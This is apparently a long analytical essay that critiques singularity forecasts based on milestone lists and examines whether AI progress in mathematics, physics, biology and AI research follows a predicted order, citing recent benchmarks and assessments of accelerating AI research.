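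The tasks that matter most for automating research may also be the hardest to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling without much improvement in judgement, although that improvement may come later.

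### When a trend breaks

Trends in AI systems, like the trends Popper warned about, last only as long as the conditions behind them, and some of those conditions have already changed. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. ECI scores nevertheless began to rise faster in late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason before they answer. Davidson mentions reinforcement learning as a cause of the recent speed-up, but the extra progress from it may be partly temporary. Companies could quickly increase the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning while that share was small, but that share can't exceed 100 per cent.

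Automated research could replace these drivers and push progress above the trend. It is therefore risky to treat the recent doubling time as a cautious middle estimate, because some of its causes may fade and others may strengthen.

The forecasters use their judgement to adjust for some of this. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they make the final date depend on the forecasters' opinions of the model as well as on the data.

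### Milestones that are also stages

The Project's milestones are a kind of stage model, since each builds on the one before. They are much more useful for forecasting than cosmic stages, for three reasons. The Project defined its milestones in advance, whereas Modis and Panov picked theirs in hindsight. Forecasters can also measure progress towards the next milestone, at least roughly, from uplift and the share of research that AI does. Finally, each step depends on a mechanism that could fail in an observable way. If a company automated all its coding and its research became no faster, that would be strong evidence against the model.

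The definitions are still imperfect, because no company is likely to fire all its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder, so people may disagree about whether one exists. Nobody has shown that the milestones must come in this order either. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, while his median date for an Automated Coder was still more than two years away. If AI becomes a superhuman researcher in some respects before it can do all the coding, the Project can reorder its milestones and recalculate. Someone who infers superintelligence from the order of physics, biology and intelligence cannot do this, because the inference depends entirely on that order.

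## Whether the acceleration lies in history or in the choice of milestones

Someone who picks milestones in hindsight, as Modis and Panov did, can unintentionally make a steady history seem to accelerate. If that happened here, the dates near 2027 in Korotayev's fits only reflect when people made the lists and can't be used to predict the future.

### How a list becomes a countdown

Suppose someone wants a list that reaches back billions of years but also includes recent events. The obvious layout is a logarithmic timeline, which gives the period from 10 to 100 years ago as much room as the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago. If the person spreads milestones evenly along it, each is 1/r as old as the one before, for some fixed ratio r. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), showed that Kurzweil's pattern then appears automatically. In Korotayev's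 terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let a be a milestone's age, counted back from the year P in which the person makes the list.
2. The next milestone has age a/r, so the gap between the two is a − a/r, or a(r − 1)/r.
3. The rate of milestones is one divided by the gap, which is C/a, where C = r/(r − 1).
4. A milestone of age a happened in the year t = P − a, so the rate is C/(P − t).

This is the formula that Korotayev fitted, except that the singularity date is now the year from which the list maker counted.

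In this example, r = 2, so C is also 2. The table shows what two people with the same habit would list, one writing in 1800 and the other in 2000.

| Age when the person made the list | Date on the list from 1800 | Date on the list from 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Milestones per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 0.125 |
| 800 | 1000 | 1200 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 1400 | 1600 | 200 | 0.5 |
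| 200 | 1600 | 1800 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1700 | 1900 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 1750 | 1950 | 25 (if the pattern continues) | 4 |

For the top row, the formula gives 2/1,600 milestones a year, or 0.125 a century, as it should. The gaps after the last milestone would add up to 50 years, as in Schmidhuber's countdown. A person writing in 1800 or 2000 therefore finds a singularity in that same year.

A list of milestones can show acceleration even if important events occur at a constant rate. Suppose exactly one important event occurs every year. Then there were 800 events between 1,600 and 800 years ago, and 50 between 100 and 50 years ago. Anyone who divides the past into periods like these, each half as long as the one before, and keeps one event from each will produce a countdown in which the gaps generally shrink toward the present.

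Korotayev's value of C for Modis's list, 2.054, corresponds to an r of about 1.95. His value for Panov's list, 1.886, corresponds to about 2.13. On both lists, then, each milestone is roughly half as old as the last. (Panov's own figure for the ratio was 2.67. Most of the difference arises because Korotayev's best fit to Panov's list had an exponent of 1.01, which he rounded to 1 without adjusting C.)

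The formula gives odd results close to the present. If each gap is half the age of the milestone before it, a milestone from a month ago should have had a successor two weeks later. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended Kurzweil's chart to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future. He said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but a biased choice of events would undermine the claim about the past too.

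Real lists are unevenly spaced, so a single late entry can move the predicted date by decades. This is one reply to defenders of the countdown, who can fairly object that the fits gave 2029 and 2027 although Modis and Panov made their lists around 2000. The last gap on Modis's list, between the cluster around 1950 and the internet, is 45 years, almost as long as the 50-year gap before it. Without the internet, the simple hyperbola that best fits his list reaches infinity in about 2003. The date from Panov's list depends less on the last entry, but his own way of extending the list gave 2004.

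### Why the curve fits so well

An R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence of a law than it looks, because Korotayev calculated both axes of his graph from the same dates. One axis shows how long ago a milestone happened, and the other depends on the gap between it and the next one. That gap can't be longer than the milestone's age, because the next milestone is also in the past, and the gap is usually a sizeable fraction of that age. The ages on Modis's list cover such a wide range that R² would barely change if a particular gap were two-thirds of the age instead of a third.

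Twenty-seven milestones scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline as long as Modis's would typically also have a high R², about 0.97. Logarithmic scales also hide errors. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that doubling or halving a value barely moves its point on a chart with two logarithmic axes. When the *Special Present* post plotted Modis's data on ordinary axes, a straight line had an R² of only 0.7. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis himself criticised Kurzweil for displaying R² "as a stamp of quality control", because a curve can have a high R² and still describe the data poorly.

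The gap between 0.97 and 0.999 needs an explanation, since it means the milestones are more evenly spaced than random ones would be. Modis's method may explain part of it. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, started with 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them much as he did in his 2025 paper. He chose the time buckets, which widen logarithmically towards the past, so that each would receive one cluster of dates. This comes very close to spacing the milestones evenly on a logarithmic timeline by design. Modis says the choice was not arbitrary, because he had already seen the clusters when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. Panov's list is about as evenly spaced as Modis's, so the buckets can't be the whole explanation.

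### What people remember

Schmidhuber, who had made a countdown of his own, suggested that people might space events this way because individuals and whole societies may give the same amount of memory to each interval as the intervals get exponentially longer towards the past. A history book would then give about as much space to events from four to eight lifetimes ago as to events from two to four lifetimes ago.

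Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on the start of Western printing around 1444, Europeans reaching America 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that, in about 1516. If the gaps kept halving, the remaining ones (12, 6, 3 years and so on) would add up to 24 years, so the historian would have expected history to converge around 1540. The historian would also have listed other events that seemed important then but are now mostly forgotten. Schmidhuber noted that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporary and so presumably shared a bias. The 1525 historian is hypothetical, though, and Schmidhuber picked the three dates because they fit.

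Better evidence comes from *Computing historical consciousness* (Pollmann and Baayen, 2001), which counted how often newspapers in six languages mentioned particular years. The number of mentions was inversely proportional to how long ago the year was. If a year of age x gets k/x mentions, all the years between ages a and 2a together get k × ln 2, whatever a is, which is Schmidhuber's rule. The pattern was largely the same whatever the language, the culture or the date of the newspapers, although people seemed to forget events more than about 50 years old in a different way from recent ones. Mentioning a year in a news story is different from calling it a turning point in history, and the counts went back only to 1200, but they show that attention to the past can follow the required curve.

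Modis raised the same doubt in his 2012 chapter, asking whether the crowding of milestones was "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. He wrote that fading memory alone could explain the crowding.

By 2025, Modis had two replies. He argued that if a list contains only a handful of the most important milestones, their importance should last. His forecasts also depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, and he thinks that period is too short for people to have forgotten anything so important.

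These are reasonable answers to the worry about forgetting, but recency bias also makes people overrate what is new. After the Renaissance and the printing press, dated 1458, Modis's 2025 list has no milestone until 1769, so it has no separate entry for the telescope or Newton's physics. It has two in the 72 years after 1951, the internet and AI. A historian writing in 1700 would surely have divided the earlier period more finely. Modis adds that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI instantly, but people can also be instantly impressed by something their descendants will ignore, as Schmidhuber's historian was.

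Attention to a subject can also accelerate faster than the subject itself. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, fitted hyperbolas to five series about AI. Only the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour pointed to a finite date, in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four better, which included test scores and the price of using a model. The comparison wasn't fair, because one of the four was a test score that can't exceed 100 per cent and another had only two data points. It still illustrates how a count of what people find remarkable can produce a singularity date by itself.

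### How independent the lists were

Korotayev's best reply to the charge of bias is that Modis and Panov used entirely different sources. Of the 30 works Panov consulted, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western books and articles, and three were in English. Korotayev analysed the Russian version of Panov's work because the later English version added sources, including four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used.

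The two men used separate sources, so copying is very unlikely, but both looked back from around the year 2000. That alone is enough to give two lists the same singularity date.

Korotayev was impressed that the date, the exponent and C all agreed. But any list whose entries are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline gives an exponent of 1, and C depends on the number of entries. With 25 milestones spaced this way between 10 billion and 50 years ago, r is 2.2 and C is 1.8. With 12 milestones C would be 1.2, and with 50 it would be 3.1. Modis ended up with 27 milestones after the Big Bang and Panov with 20, so their values of C were bound to be fairly close. The length of a list is mostly a matter of convenience. For example, Modis's own contribution and that of the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer were responses to a request for the 25 most significant milestones.

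The two men also took many of the same divisions of the past from geology and archaeology. Several of Panov's entries mark the start of a period that scientists in different countries recognize, such as the Mesozoic, the Cenozoic or the Acheulean. Geologists and archaeologists tend to divide recent time more finely, partly because more evidence survives from it. A compiler who follows their divisions will therefore find more milestones close to the present, even if he has no bias of his own.

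Modis's sources were less independent than Kurzweil's chart of 15 lists suggests. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis says he had 14 lists, two of them heavily biased by the other 12. One consisted of his own guesses, and the other was Boyer's, to which Modis had added the dates. Kurzweil reached 15 by including the average of 13 of the lists as another source.

Only one of the lists, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the present. It compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year. Modis noticed that in some stretches Sagan seemed to name an event for each month, and later for each second, as if he were "driven by the structure of the time buckets" rather than by when things happened. This is direct evidence that a timeline's layout can influence which events go on it.

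The most recent milestones largely determine the singularity date, but they have the least evidence behind them. Of the 12 lists that Modis's 2002 paper took from other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap, and he gives the milestones of the last hundred years as examples of clusters with only one entry. The singularity date therefore depends more on Modis's personal judgement than a reader would expect from the 302 dates.

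### A real cause with the same formula

The acceleration may still be real. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) proposes that it occurs because new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Suppose that M elements exist and that a combination of i of them succeeds with a weight of αⁱ, so that larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Summing over all combinations gives a rate of innovation roughly proportional to (1 + α)^M. Each new milestone then multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which produces Korotayev's hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues estimate α at 0.670 for Modis's list and 0.837 for Panov's, so each milestone raises the rate by about 67 or 84 per cent.

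The idea is plausible for technology, since a smartphone combines a telephone, a camera and a computer. But this model and a biased list lead to the same formula, so a good fit doesn't favor either explanation. Bellina and colleagues also say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones. They assumed the weights and took α from the lists, so the lists can't serve as a separate test of the model.

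Even if they are right about the cause, that doesn't establish a date for the singularity. Innovations arrive one at a time, and a model with separate steps has no singularity, as in Ord's example of yearly cycles. The stepwise and continuous versions diverge as the supposed date approaches, and Bellina and colleagues warn that their estimates of α are not useful for long-term prediction.

Bellina and colleagues also think von Foerster's population curve and the milestone curve should not be treated as products of the same process. The population itself followed a hyperbola, which they explain by interactions between pairs of people. For milestones, the rate follows a hyperbola, and their explanation involves combinations of every size. Korotayev acknowledges the mathematical difference but thinks that population growth and breakthroughs drove each other during human history. If Bellina and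 colleagues are right, the similar dates support the milestone curve less than they seem to.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would be lists of milestones that people made centuries ago. If history really follows a hyperbola towards 2029, an unbiased list from 1800 should point to a singularity around 2029. If the curve comes from how people choose events, the list should point to one around 1800. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* assumes the second outcome, claiming that Benjamin Franklin would have found a singularity in his own time if he had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, but it offers no list from that time. Cutting a modern list off at 1800 would not work as a test, because a modern person chose the earlier entries too.

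Nobody seems to have fitted the curve to lists from before 1900. Many world histories from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could supply such lists, although those that dated the Creation to about 6,000 years earlier would cover only the last few thousand years. Henry Adams's 1909 essay comes closest. His main calculation ended in 1921, only twelve years after he wrote, as the bias would predict. However, he used a different rule, and his alternative calculation ended in 2025.

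Modis's lists from 2002 and 2025 allow a small version of the test. For the milestones from the Renaissance onwards, the best-fitting simple hyperbola gives a singularity date of about 2030 on the older list and about 2053 on the newer one. The date moved by about 23 years, roughly the time between the lists. This is consistent with the singularity date moving forward with the date of the list, but a real slowdown would also make it later. Each list has only four or five gaps between these milestones, too few to fix the date to within a decade.

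Researchers could also define a milestone before collecting any events, for example as a technology that at least half of humanity came to use. Specialists in each period could then apply the definition without seeing anyone else's answers, and the researchers would fit a curve only after all the answers were in. Nobody appears to have done this for a list on the scale of Modis's or Panov's.

Predictions made from a list of milestones can't benefit from hindsight. About twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote an update confirming that the milestones predicted by the exponential curve had not appeared. We would expect this if the earlier acceleration came from how the milestones were selected, but Modis was judging a rival to the curve he favored.

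Population growth accelerated until the 1960s, and population figures don't depend on what anyone finds memorable. The human part of the milestone curve therefore probably reflects some real acceleration, but the lists can't be used to measure how much.

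## Whether AI masters fields in the order mathematics, physics, biology, intelligence

If the sequence is the order in which AI masters fields, it is much easier to test than a list of milestones reaching back billions of years, because researchers have measured AI in all four fields within the past few months. AI is more advanced in mathematics and theoretical physics than in laboratory biology, which fits the sequence. But AI research is already speeding up, even though intelligence comes last in the sequence, and AI predicted the shapes of proteins years before it could do research mathematics.

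### Mathematics and physics

In mathematics, AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in just over a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That month Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. The outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

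In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Because people had already posed the problem, the proof is better evidence of skill at solving problems than of skill at finding ones worth solving.

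*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The problems came from specialists, who were asked for the hardest ones whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One concerns how information leaves a kind of black hole in four dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

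GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without internet access, it got 46. Several of its correct answers initially looked wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors. Each agent went through the set only once, so luck could have affected the scores. An agent with a true success rate of 92 per cent would get at least 49 right about one time in twelve.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. They note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and suggest this is because physicists reach a well-defined calculation only late in their work, after choosing a theory and a question to ask about it. In their experience, agents that get stuck are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the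 physicist Tilloy (2026) similarly finds the best public models stronger than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks, but worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions.

Models scored lower on another test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, changed the theoretical conditions behind published results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the 43 problems. These scores may be lower partly because Zhang and colleagues mark each part of an answer, while Chandra and colleagues check only the final result.

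### Proteins

The results in biology look much weaker at first sight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests of minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes that would fit them. A specialised model then proposed sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other specialised models helped to choose candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the candidates and that 35, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets.

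This figure isn't comparable with the 98 per cent in physics, because a physicist needs each calculation to be right, whereas a biologist can test a batch of designs and keep the ones that work. At a hit rate of 10.9 per cent, a batch of 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one binder. But results varied a good deal between targets, with one of the five accounting for 18 of the hits and another for only one.

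OpenAI's models did better at modifying proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the three loops that each of six small antibodies uses to grip its target, 128 of 182 designs bound. But for new binders, GPT-6.2's hit rates were lower than those reported in the study that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. OpenAI replies that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and how they define binding. Even a strong binder may fail as a medicine because it is unsafe or has no useful effect in patients.

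### AI research

The stage after biology is "intelligence", and the closest thing to it that anyone can test now is AI research, the study of how to build it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste. The model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that reaches that score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

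Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise quickly at first and then flatten. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining the final few per cent, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert in half the time.

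The tasks were also deliberately easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. They checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found no major component new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, 72 per cent of which simply combined published components. These tasks therefore can't show whether AI lacks an originality that people have.

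AI does worse where expert opinion is the only standard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic as a whole company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen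 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this. Much of its evidence remains secret.

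Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. Those who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, but it could also arise because AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

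### Exceptions to the order

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest exception. In late 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. That was almost five years before the Olympiad result of July 2025, so AI solved a large problem in biology long before it mastered research mathematics.

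A defender of the order can reply that AlphaFold does only one thing, while the sequence is about general-purpose models. Results from those models did come in the predicted order, with Olympiad mathematics in 2025, physics calculations by the autumn of 2026 and protein design in November. But the dates partly reflect when people ran the tests. Models from the same GPT-6 family did the physics and designed the proteins, so the two abilities may have arrived together. Three fields also have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce the predicted one a sixth of the time.

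The order also depends on what counts as mastery. AI does better on routine expert problems in mathematics and physics than in biology. But it produced its first landmark result in biology, followed by one in mathematics in 2026, and it has not yet produced one in theoretical physics.

AI research is a weaker exception to the sequence than AlphaFold. It is speeding up while every new protein still has to wait for a laboratory test, which is the reverse of what the sequence suggests. But a field can double its pace without being mastered, so a defender of the sequence can still say that AI will master intelligence last.

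### Checking, data and experiments

A different explanation covers both exceptions. AI improves fastest at tasks that have plenty of data, require no physical experiments, and produce answers that a program or a person can check easily and reliably.

A program that can check answers helps a model learn by rewarding correct ones during training. Tilloy argues that human intelligence therefore doesn't limit how good such a model can become. Checking also helps when someone uses the model, because the model can make many attempts and the failures can be discarded. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one success. About five of the 500 answers would be right, but the user couldn't tell which without a check.

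The time each check takes also matters. Suppose a model needs feedback on 10,000 attempts to learn a task. If each check takes one second, a single computer can check them all in under three hours. A laboratory that tests 300 designs every two weeks would need about 16 months.

Existing data can remove that wait. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out through half a century of experiments. Data may even help with judgement. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models were barely better than chance at rating pitches for management research. Models they trained on journals' past decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. But those models learned which pitches resemble published work, and journals can be wrong about which ideas are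 good.

| Task | How people check an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | A program checks every step | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Comparison with a measured structure | Often close to laboratory accuracy in 2020 |
| Calculating a result in physics | Comparison with a known answer | 49 of 50 right |
| Choosing small AI experiments | A program scores the resulting model | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
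| Designing a new binder | A laboratory test | 35 of 322 bound |
| Judging AI safety proposals | Experts' opinions | 60 per cent agreement, against 77 per cent for people |

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and noted that many of them also kept AI from doing many jobs. Sixteen months later, AI had proved the hypothesis but still could not do many of those jobs. This fits the explanation that easy checking helped AI past the obstacles in mathematics.

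Once AI has mastered a task, people can too easily decide that it was checkable all along, so a fair test of the explanation would rate tasks for checkability beforehand. The explanation also doesn't predict when AI will master a checkable task. Lean could check proofs for years before AI could find important ones.

To some extent, results also get harder to check later in the sequence, since much of biology requires experiments, unlike mathematical proofs. This would explain why the sequence looks roughly right even if the order itself doesn't influence what AI learns.

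### What each explanation predicts

If AI masters fields in this order, it should produce breakthroughs across physics before it does so in biology, and in AI research last. If progress depends instead on checking, data and experiments, AI should master some parts of every field before others. It would then settle conjectures before it invents new branches of mathematics, and do calculations in physics before it chooses good theories. It could master the parts of biology that a computer can check before the conceptual parts of mathematics, and physics that depends on slow experiments could come later than both.

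The evidence so far suggests that AI masters some kinds of work within each field before others, rather than mastering whole fields in order. AI solves open problems in mathematics but has little record of proposing important ones. Agents handle calculations in physics almost perfectly but have made no notable breakthrough. In AI research, they do well when they can see their score and worse when they can't.

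A faster laboratory would be a good test of whether AI progress in a field depends on how easily results can be checked. If it does, progress in biology should speed up as soon as robots cut the time needed to test a protein from two weeks to a day, even with the same AI model, but the proposed sequence of fields gives no reason to expect that.

Some important ideas are hard to check even in a science with good data. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, notes that Copernicus's model of the planets, which used circular orbits, was less accurate than the older Earth-centred model. An AI rewarded only for accurate predictions would have rejected the better idea. If AI advances fastest where results are easy to check, it could therefore also be slow to make this kind of discovery in any field, including physics.

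### From mathematics to AI research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.
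2. It made this progress mainly through persistence and by connecting known ideas, without inventing new theories.
3. Mathematicians value new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method trains better models, so persistence and known ideas are worth more to them.
4. AI research also has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.
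5. AI will therefore soon match the best AI researchers, and automated research will compress many years of progress into one.

Patel's argument relies on a real similarity between two kinds of work, and doesn't depend on mathematics being the first stage. As an example, he reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. TasteVal gives independent support, since the human experts also worked mostly by combining published components.

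Patel concedes that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. He quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His reply is fair if AI research can also advance without that ability, as the third step assumes.

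In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that someone must define a good measure before it can be improved. In her view, turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposes several measures, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that AI methods tend to spread beyond the task they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and tested early reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and both proved useful much more widely.

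This answers part of the objection. The measures Patel lists are reasonable signs of general ability, but none of them shows whether a model has become a better biologist or manager. Wu's objection also fits what happened when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method.

Checking a result can also take far more resources in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a finished proof without an experiment, but a training method that works on one chip may fail in the largest models. In this respect, AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory biology. METR's finding that progress has already doubled suggests that the resources needed for checking have not been prohibitive so far.

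Jacob Hilton makes the opposing case in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He thinks that for several years around 2030, AI could be far better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but worse at most office jobs. World output would grow by less than 10 per cent a year during that time. Hilton says AI could reach this level in mathematics without feedback from automated AI research. If he is right, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that such feedback has begun. He does not rule out an intelligence explosion, so his view conflicts more with Patel's conclusion than with the results in mathematics.

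### One field and superintelligence

Success in one field never shows that superintelligence has arrived, because a superintelligence has to excel at virtually everything. If AI remains clearly worse than people in even one broad field, it is not yet superintelligent. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

People have previously expected too much from AI's success in one field. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win an Olympiad gold medal would be a general intelligence. Sanderson thought the medal would be one more benchmark for AI to pass. Patel now says Sanderson was right.

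The results in mathematics still make superintelligence more plausible. They refute the idea that machines can't outdo people at the hardest kinds of reasoning. They are also better evidence than AlphaFold, because the models that produced them can attempt many other tasks.

Success in AI research would matter more than success in any other field, because it could help AI improve in all the others. How much it helps depends on whether the gains extend to work that nobody can check quickly. We can't tell from METR's estimate whether they do, because the doubling METR found applies only to well-specified tasks.

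## How dated forecasts have fared and what stages add to trends

AI's progress follows the supposed order of fields only loosely, but a stage model could still be useful if the dates people take from it turn out right. Some of those dates have passed, and we can score each one fairly by asking whether the forecaster defined the event in advance, whether it happened on time, and whether the date came from the stages.

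| Forecast | Defined in advance? | On time? | Date from the stages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: thought reaches its limit in 1921 | No | Nobody can tell | Yes |
| Adams: the same, in about 2025 | No | Nobody can tell | Yes |
| Schmidhuber: a radical change by 2015 | No | Nobody can tell | Yes |
| Panov's list, as Korotayev fitted it: acceleration ends by about 2027 | Partly | Open | Yes |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Mostly | Open | No, from computing prices and brain research |
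| Modis: a milestone around 2033 | No | Ten years early, if it was AI | Yes |
| Schmidhuber: history converges between 2030 and 2040 | Partly | Open | Yes |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity in 2045 | Partly | Open | No, from computing prices |

None of these forecasts has yet met all three criteria. When the date came from the stages, the predicted event was usually too vague to check. Von Foerster's population formula could be checked because it predicted a quantity, and it failed.

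Adams's predicted event is the vaguest. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, he wrote that it "might mean little or much" if society came to think in terms of ether. It could amount to pure mathematics and metaphysics, which individuals had often reached already. He also thought society had passed through earlier phases without fully realizing it, so the last one could have passed unnoticed too. To argue that the forecast had come true, an admirer could have cited Einstein's newly famous and very mathematical theory of space and time in 1921, or AI models' strong results at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, remarks on how close Adams's second date, 2025, is to 2027, but Adams got it by adding a round hundred years to one phase.

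Schmidhuber made one checkable claim about his 2015 date, that some computers would by then match a brain in raw computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 reached that level by Kurzweil's estimate of roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second per brain, although other estimates differ enormously. But Schmidhuber based that claim on Moore's law, not on his halving intervals. He never specified what the radical change would be, and his series of lifetimes puts it in 2020 rather than 2015. Deep learning, the transformer and ChatGPT could all count as a radical change around those years. He also warned readers about his own motives, since he was born in 1963, badly wanted to see history converge, and did not expect to live long past 2040.

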